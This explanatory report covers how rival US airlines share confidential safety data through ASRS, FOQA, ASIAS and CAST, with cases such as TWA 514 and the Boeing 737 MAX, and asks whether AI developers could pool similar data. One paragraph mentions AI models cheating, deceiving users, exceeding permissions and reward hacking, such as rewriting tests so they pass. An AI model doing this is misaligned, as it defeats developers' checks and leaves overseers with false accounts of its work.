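# Sharing safety data among rival airlines, and whether AI developers could do the same

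## Who holds airline safety data

US airlines compete for passengers on price, routes and schedules, but they also volunteer confidential records of what goes wrong on their flights, and their competitors learn from them. Pilots and mechanics report their own mistakes, airlines contribute recordings from flights that landed without trouble, and a joint group of companies, unions and government officials agrees on what to change. The oldest part of the arrangement is a reporting system, dating from 1976, that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for and NASA runs. In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed something similar for artificial intelligence.

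### The parties

Most of the data comes from the airlines. Their crews and mechanics make or notice the mistakes, and their aircraft carry the recorders. Scheduled airlines also had until March 2018 to set up a safety management system, a formal routine for finding hazards, judging the risk and checking that the remedy worked. All 70 met the deadline, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

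Manufacturers such as Boeing build the aircraft and depend on the airlines to learn how a design holds up in service. The unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, represent many of the people whose errors the reports describe. A pilot who admits to a mistake could lose a job or a license over it, so the unions care a great deal about who can read these reports.

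The FAA does two jobs that many countries give to separate bodies. It runs air traffic control, and it regulates the safety of airlines, manufacturers and crews, as the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation—Report 2* (2024) explains. Its controllers handle more than 18 million flights a year. As the National Academies point out, the regulator cannot check every design decision or watch every flight, so it has to rely on companies to find their own problems and, ideally, to talk about them. Under a reorganization that the FAA (2026) announced in January, an Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Organization handles the regulatory work, while a new office brings together safety management that five parts of the agency used to do separately.

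The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also houses the FAA, and moved it out in 1974, reasoning that an accident may expose failings in the department's own work. The board found such failings after a panel filling an unused exit came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 climbing out of Portland, Oregon, in January 2024. It blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its factory staff and named the FAA's weak enforcement as a contributing cause, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed.

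NASA, which does aviation research as well as spaceflight, neither employs airline pilots nor licenses them. The FAA therefore has NASA receive and analyze reports from pilots and others. *Safety, Accident, and Hazard Reports* (2015), a chapter of the FAA's manual for pilots, calls NASA an "independent third party" in this role.

### Accident, incident and near miss

These words overlap in everyday speech, but two of them have legal definitions in US aviation. The definitions are in the federal rule *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), available online in the eCFR.

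An *accident* is an event in the operation of an aircraft in which a person dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off. Serious injuries include most broken bones, but not simple fractures of fingers, toes or the nose. Substantial damage must affect the aircraft's strength, performance or handling and would normally require major repair. The rule excludes dented skin, burst tires, damage to the landing gear and the failure of a single engine when the damage is limited to that engine, so a flight can lose an engine and return to the airport without counting as an accident.

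An *incident* is anything short of an accident that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". The words "could affect" make the category very wide.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The rule gives no general definition of the term, although most near misses would count as incidents. The FAA does define one kind, the near midair collision, as an event in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could have collided, or in which a crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. The second criterion depends on a crew member's judgment, as does much of what the industry knows about near misses.

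Organizations count accidents differently. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body of more than 370 airlines, leaves out small aircraft and sets its own damage threshold, which is repairs costing more than $1 million or a tenth of the hull's reserve value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the $1 million figure for inflation since 2005, so milder events have gradually entered its totals.

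### Why accidents teach too little

Using its own definition of an accident, IATA (2026) counted 51 worldwide in 2025, eight of them fatal, among 38.7 million flights. The rate fell from one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

American figures are lower still. US air carriers had 31 accidents in 2018, one of which was fatal and killed one person, according to the NTSB's *Summary of US Civil Aviation Accidents for Calendar Year 2018*. In 2024, none of the 321 deaths in US civil aviation involved a scheduled airline, according to preliminary figures in the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The previous major crash of a US airliner was in February 2009, according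 to *DC plane crash marks first major commercial crash in US* (Sweeney, 2025).

This record leaves an airline's safety analysts with few fatal accidents to study. At IATA's worldwide rate of one per 5.6 million flights, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would expect a fatal accident about once every 15 years. Several years without one would be only weak evidence that the airline was safer than average. If fatal accidents occur at random with probability *r* per flight, the chance of seeing none in *n* flights is about *e*^(−*rn*), which drops to 5% only when *n* reaches roughly 3/*r*. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate was better than one in 5.6 million, the airline would need about 17 million flights without a fatal accident, which would take 46 years. A manager who changes a landing procedure needs to know much sooner whether the change helped.

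Pooling accident data from around the world is of limited help because the remaining accidents have little in common. The FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) cites the small number of accidents and their lack of common causes as a reason for gathering other kinds of data. The most frequent accidents are also not the deadliest. IATA found that the most frequent types in 2025 were tail strikes, landing gear events, runway excursions (an aircraft leaving the runway) and ground damage. Loss of control in flight, a leading cause of death over the years, did not occur. Two crashes accounted for more than 77% of the year's deaths on board.

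Learning from accidents is also slow. Investigations routinely take more than a year, and only 63% of those from 2019 to 2023 produced a final report in line with the international rules.

Data on near misses and minor errors can make up for the scarcity of accidents, because these events are far more common and can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone. But the data helps only if someone acts on it. In *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, given to the Senate in 2026, Bedford conceded that the airspace system had shown warning signs before the Washington collision. "The issue was not a lack of data," he said; the failure was in not acting on it. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) likewise attributes the crash partly to how the FAA and the Army managed risk.

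### Three flows of information

Safety information leaves an airline by three routes. People hand it over on very different terms in each, so it helps to consider the routes separately.

The law requires an airline to notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of any event on a fixed list of serious incidents. The list includes an in-flight fire, a failure of the flight controls, the loss of power from two or more engines on a large aircraft, a landing on a taxiway, and a runway conflict in which a crew has to act at once to avoid a collision. The notice includes the aircraft's registration and the captain's name. The airline must also file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but after a listed incident it files one only if the board asks. Mandatory reporting therefore covers grave events reliably but captures little else. For example, an airline does not normally have to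 notify the NTSB when a crew misreads an altitude, notices the mistake and climbs back.

**What investigators collect.** After an accident, the airline must preserve the wreckage and every relevant record, including the flight and voice recorders, until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. Investigators can then examine a single event in great depth. In the Portland case, they found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The NTSB issued 1,357 aviation reports in 2025, covering private flying as well as airlines, and only six of them led to new safety recommendations. The agency publishes its findings and names the companies at fault.

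Airlines and their staff volunteer safety data, mostly reports that employees write about events they took part in or saw, and recordings from ordinary flights. This data is valuable for its volume. The FAA credits voluntary programs with giving airlines and government a view into millions of operations. Its weakness is that contributors can stop without anyone outside noticing. An airline might withhold data if it expects a competitor to use it in advertising, and a pilot might not report an event if they expect the report to be used in a disciplinary hearing.

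The same event can be reported through more than one program. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower. Taxiway landings must be reported, but a bare notification would have recorded only that this one took place. The crew also reported it through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which a joint committee of airline, union and FAA representatives reviews employees' reports, and they talked freely about why it had happened. They could see only the taxiway lights, because water had got into an electrical box and put out the runway lights. The next crew could have faced the same hazard. The FAA uses this story to promote its own approach, so it is not a neutral source, but the example shows that a voluntary report can add the cause of an event to the required notification.

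The NTSB has only limited access to the data that airlines volunteer. Under a November 2012 agreement, it can obtain summaries case by case after a formal request, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organization.

Volunteered information is the subject here. The other two flows come in only where they touch it.

### Four programs

Four US programs handle most of this volunteered material. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes confidential reports from anyone involved in aviation, and NASA, which runs it, is not allowed to tell the FAA who sent them. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), the US name for flight-data monitoring, an airline routinely analyzes recordings from its ordinary flights. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) pools reports and flight data from many airlines so analysts can look for hazards no single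 airline would spot. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the FAA and the industry formed in 1997, uses such findings to agree on specific safety changes that its members carry out.

| Program | Who sends | What they send | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others | Confidential accounts of unsafe events | NASA, which removes identifying details before adding the reports to a database |
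| FOQA | An airline's own aircraft | Recordings of ordinary flights | The airline's analysts; the FAA sees combined figures without names |
| ASIAS | Airlines, business operators, manufacturers, repair firms | Safety reports and flight data | A joint government and industry program |
| CAST | ASIAS analysts | Findings on known and emerging risks | Industry, labor and government members, who agree on changes |

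### The question for AI

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models sometimes misbehave, meaning that they do something the developer did not want, such as cheating on a task, deceiving a user or exceeding their permissions. In one form of misbehavior, called reward hacking, a model satisfies the measure of success on a task without doing what the task was for. A model told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests, for example. Each developer sees such events in its own models, and a rival training a similar model might well want to know about them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which introduces a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, cites ASRS as a precedent and notes that AI still has no widely adopted framework for sharing operational failures in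 confidence. It focuses on security incidents and near misses in AI systems of every kind. The question here is limited to frontier developers but extends beyond security incidents and near misses. It is whether these developers could pool data on how reliable their models are and how they misbehave, as rival airlines pool their safety data.

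## What it means to treat safety as noncompetitive

Rival airlines pool safety data under an understanding called precompetitive, or noncompetitive, safety. They share what they learn about hazards and do not use it to win customers from one another. This restriction protects the sharing, because airlines would stop contributing if their records appeared in a competitor's advertisements.

The understanding that airlines don't compete on safety is narrow. They still compete on fares, schedules and routes, and any of them may spend more on training than the others.

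### Practices that resemble it

In *Gentlemen's Agreement*, William Voss (2010), then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, described airlines' long-standing custom of not speaking ill of one another's safety efforts. He thought the custom might be outdated. It does not require airlines to share safety information, so two airlines could follow it for decades without telling each other anything useful.

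Setting joint standards also differs from pooling reports, because a standard sets out what everyone should do, whereas pooled reports can reveal a problem that no standard yet addresses. Voss mentions the industry standard for the bolts that hold on an aircraft's wings, and the safety audit that an airline has to pass to join IATA. Voss also wanted the industry to set its standards in public and name the companies that refused to meet them, which would be hard to combine with a promise of confidentiality.

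Airlines can share safety information with rivals without making it public. The NTSB publishes accident reports that identify the companies involved. By contrast, the FAA describes Infoshare, a twice-yearly meeting where airlines, unions and manufacturers discuss safety problems, as a "protected environment", and passengers can't use what is said there to choose between airlines. Infoshare began with a handful of operators and by 2018 drew more than 800 safety professionals.

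Competition authorities worry about collusion, such as airlines agreeing to raise fares or cut flights, which would enrich the airlines at their passengers' expense. Airlines can pool reports about misread altitudes without disclosing fares or planned capacity. The distinction is less clear when the safety remedy itself restricts output, as it would if airlines agreed to stop serving a difficult airport in high winds, and antitrust law has to deal with such cases.

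### How the industry states the norm

A common account credits the norm to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). James Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, wrote in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025, first published in The Conversation) that the group "decided early on" that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their data openly. He cites no document or founding member for the decision. Part of the norm is probably older than CAST. Voss wrote that there had "always been" a gentlemen's agreement, which suggests that airlines stayed silent about safety before they organized data sharing.

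*Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation* (Hart, 2018) gives one reason rival airlines would want to share safety data. The fatal accident rate of US airlines had fallen for decades but levelled off in the early 1990s, while forecasters expected flying to double within 15 to 20 years. At the same rate, twice as many flights would mean twice as many fatal accidents. Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, recalls that the industry feared this would unduly alarm the public, even though each flight would be as safe as before.

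Airlines may stay silent about safety even without an agreement to do so. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* starts from a standard economic model in which two sellers earn more by offering different levels of quality, because the difference lets them avoid a price war. Under that model, one airline should offer exceptional safety at a high fare and another should offer less safety at a lower fare. Mainstream airlines in the same region don't do this, and their safety records are usually too similar for statisticians to tell apart.

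Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, attributes this mainly to passengers' inability to observe the probability of a crash. They can compare fares and legroom, but they will not pay extra for a reduction in risk that they cannot see. Advertising safety might also remind people that aircraft crash, and so reduce business for every airline. If Savage is right, airlines give up little by not competing on safety, while companies whose customers could readily compare safety would give up much more.

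Even in aviation, passengers have a real difference in safety to consider where airlines from richer and poorer countries fly the same routes. Savage cites work by Arnold Barnett on the years 2000 to 2007, which put the risk of death at about 1 in 14 million flights for airlines of rich countries such as Canada and Japan, 1 in 2 million for those of newly industrialized countries, and 1 in 800,000 for those of the rest of the developing world.

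### The argument for sharing

The case for pooling safety data among rivals rests on four premises:

1. Rivals face the same hazards.
2. One airline's crash hurts the others.
3. The data reveal little of commercial value.
4. Contributors receive about as much as they give.

Shared hazards are the easiest to demonstrate. Most airlines fly the same planes, as the analyst Richard Aboulafia pointed out in Marketplace's *When disasters happen all airlines are affected* (2015), and they use the same airports and controllers. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that the warning sometimes sounded when pilots saw no danger, and that crews were becoming desensitized to it. Any airline with the same equipment had good reason to want to know this. After a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out and flew the plane into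 a mountain in 2015, Norwegian and Air Canada, whose cockpit doors also locked, quickly announced that they would require two people in the cockpit at all times.

The commercial value of safety data is harder to rule out. A report that a crew misread an altitude reveals nothing about future fares, but recordings of thousands of flights might show how an airline saves fuel. A bad safety record would also be valuable to a competitor willing to advertise it. Whether safety data is noncompetitive therefore depends partly on airlines following the norm of not competing on safety, and on how well the recipient of the data hides which airline it came from.

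A large airline supplies more records than a small one, but it also gains more, because it has more flights on which to use what it learns. If a finding cuts the risk on every flight by the same amount, an airline with twenty times the flights gets twenty times the benefit. The imbalance between careful and careless airlines matters more. A company with an excellent training department may teach its rivals a great deal and learn little in return.

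Voss complained that many leading airlines go well beyond the legal minimum, and that a competitor that does only the minimum can undercut them on cost. Savage describes a similar temptation for an airline to save money on prevention now and charge the usual fare, since several years may pass before its accident record shows the difference. Pooling data makes it cheaper to be safe, but it does not force any airline to spend the money, and confidentiality may help a laggard pass for a mainstream airline. This is a good reason to keep inspectors and minimum standards alongside the pool, but a weaker reason to abandon it, since passengers could not identify most laggards before the pool existed either.

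### Whether one airline's crash hurts the others

The premise about crashes is the one economists have tested. A crash can affect a rival airline in two opposite ways. Frightened passengers may fly less with every airline (*spillover*), which hurts the rival, or they may avoid the airline that crashed and book with a competitor (*switching*), which helps it. The rival's accounts show only the net effect.

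Airlines have insurance against most direct costs of an accident but cannot insure against losing customers. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, estimated how far demand departed from its expected level after accidents. They found little or no effect before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterward. Savage, drawing on the same work, puts the loss to the airline that crashed at 10–15% of one month's traffic, based on US data from 1960 to 1985. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the upper figure at about $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. Shares in the airline that crashed lost much less value, $4.5 million on average.

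These sums are small compared with the human toll of a crash. They may be somewhat too low because, as Savage notes, an airline may cut fares after a crash to keep its customers. Still, if passengers barely punish the airline that crashed, they are unlikely to punish its rivals severely.

Evidence from Taiwan suggests a stronger reaction. Savage reports a study by Wong and Yeh, covering 1981 to 1999, in which an airline that crashed lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months on average. Traffic on other airlines temporarily fell by 5%. That figure already counts any passengers who switched to them from the airline that crashed, so the other airlines lost more passengers than they gained from switching.

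More recent US evidence points the same way but is less rigorous. After the Washington collision of January 2025 and a run of other mishaps, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that ticket sales had weakened and that major airlines' financial expectations had fallen. The report doesn't show how much of the weakness came from fear of flying.

Most of the other evidence comes from share prices. In an event study, economists estimate how a company's shares would have moved with the wider market and treat the remainder, the *abnormal return*, as the effect of the event. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, used this method to separate the two effects. They measured how far each airline's market overlapped with that of the airline that crashed, and then fitted a relationship that in its simplest form is

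abnormal return = *a* + *b* × overlap.

The constant *a* measures a crash's effect on an airline with no overlap, which can't gain switching passengers. If *a* is negative, there is a spillover. If *b* is positive, direct competitors do better than distant ones, as expected if passengers switch. Bosch and colleagues found support for both effects. This is awkward for data sharing because switching offsets more of the spillover when two airlines compete more closely, so an airline's nearest rivals have the least to lose from its crash.

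*Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals' share prices fell after large disasters but rose when few people died. People seem to see a small accident as one company's problem, while a disaster makes them think about flying in general.

Share prices are an imperfect guide to passengers' behavior. Kaplanski and Levy (2010), in *Sentiment and stock prices*, estimated that the stock market lost an average of more than $60 billion after an aviation disaster, although the actual economic loss was no more than $1 billion. Prices reversed within two days. A brief fall in a rival's shares could therefore reflect investors' mood as much as lost bookings. This result weakens the case for a large spillover more than it weakens Bosch and colleagues' comparison between close and distant competitors, because a general bad mood should affect both groups of competitors.

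Among manufacturers, switching appears to be the stronger effect. In *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025) studied eight nonfatal events from the first half of 2024, including the loss of a panel on the Alaska Airlines flight from Portland, several later incidents and an NTSB report. The table gives average abnormal returns from the day before each event.

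| Company | To the day after | To five days after |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.7% | −6.3% |
| Airbus | +2.1% | +3.9% |
| Embraer | +2.5% | +3.6% |
| 55 listed airlines | −0.5% (not significant) | −0.8% (not significant) |

Investors evidently treated these events as Boeing's troubles and as good news for its competitors. Airlines with the most Boeing aircraft in their fleets lost about 1.5% over the shorter period, while those with the fewest gained about 1.2%, a difference not visible in the average for all airlines. Some of the eight events came within days of each other, so they are not fully separate tests, and none shows what would follow a crash with hundreds of deaths.

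An engine maker that supplies several competing airlines has a clearer interest in the safety of all of them than any one airline has in the safety of its rivals. Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers*, found that engine makers' shares lost an average of 1.64% in a day after a disaster, and that the companies suffered whether or not their engines had contributed. A shared supplier also has less to gain when passengers move from one of its customers to another.

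### When helping a rival pays

An airline has a financial reason to help a rival avoid a crash if the crash would cost it more through fear of flying than it would gain from the rival's passengers. Suppose airline A crashes. Fear of flying costs its rival B $30 million, and B earns $20 million from passengers who switch from A. B is $10 million worse off than if A had not crashed, so it has a reason to help A avoid the crash. If fewer people were frightened and B lost only $5 million, it would come out $15 million ahead and would gain nothing from warning A.

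In general, if *S* is the spillover and *G* is the gain from switching, B benefits from preventing A's crash only while *S* is greater than *G*. Sharing also has costs, such as analysts' time and the risk that a record ends up in court. If B's information lowers the probability of A's crash by *d*, and sharing it costs *c*, then one-way help pays only when

*d* × (*S* − *G*) > *c*.

Even in the favorable case, the incentive is weak. Preventing the crash saves A 100 and B 10, so it is worth 110 to the two airlines together, but B will count only its own 10. If B's warning lowers the probability of the crash by one in a thousand, B has reason to spend no more than 0.01 on giving it.

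An exchange can be worthwhile for B even when switching outweighs the spillover, because B also receives information that makes it safer. Suppose that A's information lowers B's risk by as much as B's information lowers A's, and that a crash would cost B 100 too. B then saves 100 for each crash of its own that it avoids, far more than the 10 it saves when A avoids one. In the case where B profits by 15 from A's crash, a fair exchange still leaves B 85 ahead.

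But B could do better by taking A's information and offering nothing useful in return, which would let it keep the full 100. Where the spillover is larger than the switching gain, B gains another 10 by sharing honestly, so it has no reason to hold back apart from the burden of sharing. The condition therefore separates pools whose members have their own reasons to contribute from pools that need some way to make them contribute, such as giving access only to those who do.

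Judging by the evidence from crashes, the condition probably holds for airline disasters with many deaths but not for minor accidents. That suits a program meant to prevent disasters, because B's incentive depends on the accident that the pooled information might prevent, even if the near miss it describes was trivial. For aircraft manufacturers, the condition looks doubtful, at least when the public can see whose product failed.

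### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a hard case for the norm of treating safety as noncompetitive because the company knew things about the aircraft that others badly needed to know. The MAX was the twelfth version derived from the 737, and the FAA certified the first model on March 8, 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

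Both aircraft had new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In each crash, the failure of a single sensor triggered MCAS, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). The sensor measures the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. MCAS forced the aircraft into dives that the crews could not recover from.

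After an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Boeing had assumed that pilots could overcome an MCAS malfunction. Yet in a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA.

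The committee's staff concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and MAX pilots, and had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. Boeing described the system to airlines in November 2018, after the Lion Air crash. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

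An alert on the pilots' display was supposed to show when the MAX's two angle sensors disagreed. Boeing had certified the alert as a standard feature, but it did not work on about 80% of the fleet, and the company failed to disclose this, according to the committee's findings as reported by Business Jet Traveler. In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that its engineers had discovered the fault in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It discussed the fault with the FAA only after the Lion Air crash. Boeing maintained that the alert was not necessary for safe flight.

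Airlines care a great deal about fuel costs, and Boeing needed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Cró and colleagues describe an extensive effort to cut costs and keep the program on schedule, and the House staff listed production pressure among the main causes of the failure. Boeing also had a financial interest in how much pilots had to learn, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Information about MCAS therefore had commercial value, contrary to one of the premises for sharing, though this doesn't prove that Boeing kept quiet because of Airbus.

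The argument that the norm would have required Boeing to tell Airbus about MCAS is weak. Airbus did not use MCAS, so its engineers could have drawn only general lessons, such as not relying on one sensor. The news would have been much more useful to its sales staff. Investors' reactions in 2024 also suggest that Airbus gains when Boeing has problems, which gives Airbus little reason to share its own safety information in return.

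But the airlines that had bought the aircraft, the pilots who were flying it and the FAA, which had certified it, had a greater need to know than Airbus. Precompetitive safety is an understanding among rivals, and it does not settle what a seller owes its customers or its regulator. Airlines could not have filled the gap by pooling their own data either, because they could report only what they had already experienced in flight, while Boeing had test results from years earlier.

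A manufacturer can join a sharing program, and Boeing belonged to CAST throughout, but its membership did not reveal the 737 MAX's flaws in time. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command.

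## Confidential reports to a body that cannot punish

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while descending toward Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same clearance at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

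The TWA flight was about 44 nautical miles from Dulles, in bad weather, when a controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, a minimum altitude that applied only much closer to the airport. He noticed the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby stretch of the route, but decided it did not apply to him. According to the NTSB's *CFIT, Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, N54328, Berryville, Virginia* (1974), where CFIT stands for controlled flight into terrain, the crew believed a controller would not clear them for the approach until they were past all the obstacles, while the controller expected them to follow the altitudes on the chart. The aircraft hit the mountain at about 1,670 feet, still 25 nautical miles from the airport.

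The NTSB left the other airline unnamed, but NASA's *ASRS* identifies it as United. In January 1974 United had started an internal program that let pilots report safety problems anonymously, and it promised not to punish them for what they reported. In October a crew reported that it had descended to 1,800 feet too early on the way into Dulles and realized this only after landing.

United investigated the event. One of its representatives contacted the Dulles tower and concluded that controllers would in future clear flights for this approach about 30 miles out and watch them on radar when they had time. Several other United pilots read the chart correctly when the company reviewed it with them. United decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA, and reminded its crews in a notice to check the minimum altitudes before descending.

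United seems to have treated the event as a misunderstanding that a reminder would fix, and it had no established way to reach another airline's pilots. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that United kept quiet to gain an advantage over TWA. Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, goes further than the NTSB and states that the FAA received the information at the time. If so, the FAA had no means of passing it on to the airlines either.

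TWA and the US Air Force had already told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the words "cleared for the approach". But TWA's pilots did not know that a crew had just come close to hitting a particular mountain because of those words.

Other pilots and controllers may have known of similar hazards and said nothing. Witnesses told the NTSB that people did not report unsafe conditions to their employers or the FAA because they feared punishment.

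### From the FAA to NASA

The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), if someone reported a violation within five days, the agency would not discipline anyone involved. The exceptions were accidents, crimes, reckless flying, gross negligence and willful misconduct. The reports went to an FAA office in Washington, and the agency would protect a reporter's name as far as the law allowed if the reporter asked in writing.

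These terms were in some ways more generous than today's, but they did not win people's trust. A pilot had to send an admission of error to the agency that could suspend the pilot's license, and rely on that agency not to use it. Reynard, who directed ASRS, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that misgivings about the FAA's double role soon became obvious, and that the FAA turned to NASA for this reason. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA began taking reports on April 15, 1976. NASA also wanted the data for its own research on human error.

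The FAA's program had less than a year to work, so its failure is limited evidence. Still, it suggests that a promise not to punish is much less convincing when it comes from the body that hands out punishments.

### The four principles

NASA's researchers designed ASRS to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

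Reporting is voluntary because NASA wants explanations. Reynard argues that a mandatory system may bring in more reports, but that people tend to fill them in superficially, especially if they don't trust how others will use the reports. A volunteer who wants a problem fixed is more likely to describe the confusion or fatigue behind a mistake. By the mid-1990s ASRS had received more than 297,000 reports, and over 70% described human errors, often the reporter's own.

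The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it but hides the name from everyone else, whereas the author of an anonymous report is unknown even to the recipient. United's program accepted anonymous reports. ASRS asks for a name and contact details so that an analyst can call the reporter with questions and NASA can issue a receipt that the reporter can later show to the FAA. NASA then removes the identifying details, which makes the report anonymous, so the reporter has to trust NASA to keep their name secret only for a short time.

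The FAA promises not to use the reports against people and, within limits, not to penalize those who file them.

The program is independent partly because NASA cannot fine or suspend anyone. Its analysts are retired controllers, retired mechanics, and active and retired pilots, and NASA also protects independence by not letting them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. The FAA funds most of the operation, but NASA pays for the director, which Connell, a later director, says protects the program's independence. An advisory committee with members from across aviation reviews proposed changes before NASA makes them.

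Sending reports to an outside body also helps with rivalry between airlines. NASA points out that a company that keeps its reports in-house might suppress one that makes it look bad or puts it at a competitive disadvantage. NASA doesn't compete with airlines, so it has no such motive.

### What happens to a report

Suppose an airline's first officer misreads a chart, descends too early and climbs back. To report it, the first officer fills in a form on the ASRS website or on paper. The main part of the form asks what happened, and an identification strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the report with the date and time of receipt. Some airlines also send NASA copies of the reports their employees file under ASAP.

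Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They assign it to broad categories, decide how urgently to handle it and match it with any other reports of the same event. If the captain and the controller also reported the event, all three accounts go into a single record. If the report describes an accident or a crime, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the reporter's name.

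Analysts then choose which reports to study more closely. According to Connell, they fully analyze every report in five serious categories: near midair collisions, flight toward terrain, loss of control, critical equipment problems and critical conflicts on the ground. Our first officer's early descent might count as flight toward terrain. InvestigateWest found that only about 20% of reports went beyond the first screening and received full processing, at a time when the program's budget had been flat since 1997.

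An analyst may call the first officer to clarify a point, such as which altitude each pilot thought applied. This is known as a callback. The analyst can't call the captain or the airline to check the story, because ASRS's mandate forbids analysts from verifying or refuting a report through other people.

NASA sends the identification strip back to the first officer as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Analysts then de-identify the report by removing the names of people and companies and any other details that could identify them. According to the FAA, until 1995 they even removed the make and model of the aircraft, which must have made the older records much less useful to anyone studying a particular design.

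Next, the analyst codes the report, labeling it with standard terms so that researchers can find it among thousands of others. The codes cover the type of event, the factors that contributed to it, and what Reynard calls recovery factors, the reasons the event did not become an accident. In this case, one recovery factor might be that the captain noticed the altitude. After a second check, the record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original.

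NASA can warn others about a hazard that might endanger another crew before this process is finished. Once analysts have removed the identifying details, NASA can send an alert message to whoever has the power to fix the problem, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA, though it has no authority to order a repair. It sends urgent matters as Alert Bulletins and the rest as For Your Information notices.

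The first officer's account might also appear in *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter that NASA has published since 1979. It prints excerpts from reports so that pilots and others can learn from them, and it typically gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. If it had existed in October 1974, it would have been an obvious place for the United crew's story, but a monthly newsletter might not have reached TWA's pilots in time. An Alert Bulletin about the approach would have been more likely to.

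### The waiver of penalties

The FAA makes two promises to people who report. The first is not to use an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, requires this, and lawyers call it *use immunity*. The second is to waive the penalty for the event itself, which the FAA can do even when it has learned of the event from someone else. This is *transactional immunity*.

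The terms of the second promise are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current circular. The FAA will not impose a civil penalty or suspend a certificate, such as a pilot's license, if all of these conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence that calls for action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709.
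3. The FAA has not found, in an earlier enforcement action, that the person broke aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

Air traffic controllers covered by a separate reporting program are outside this policy.

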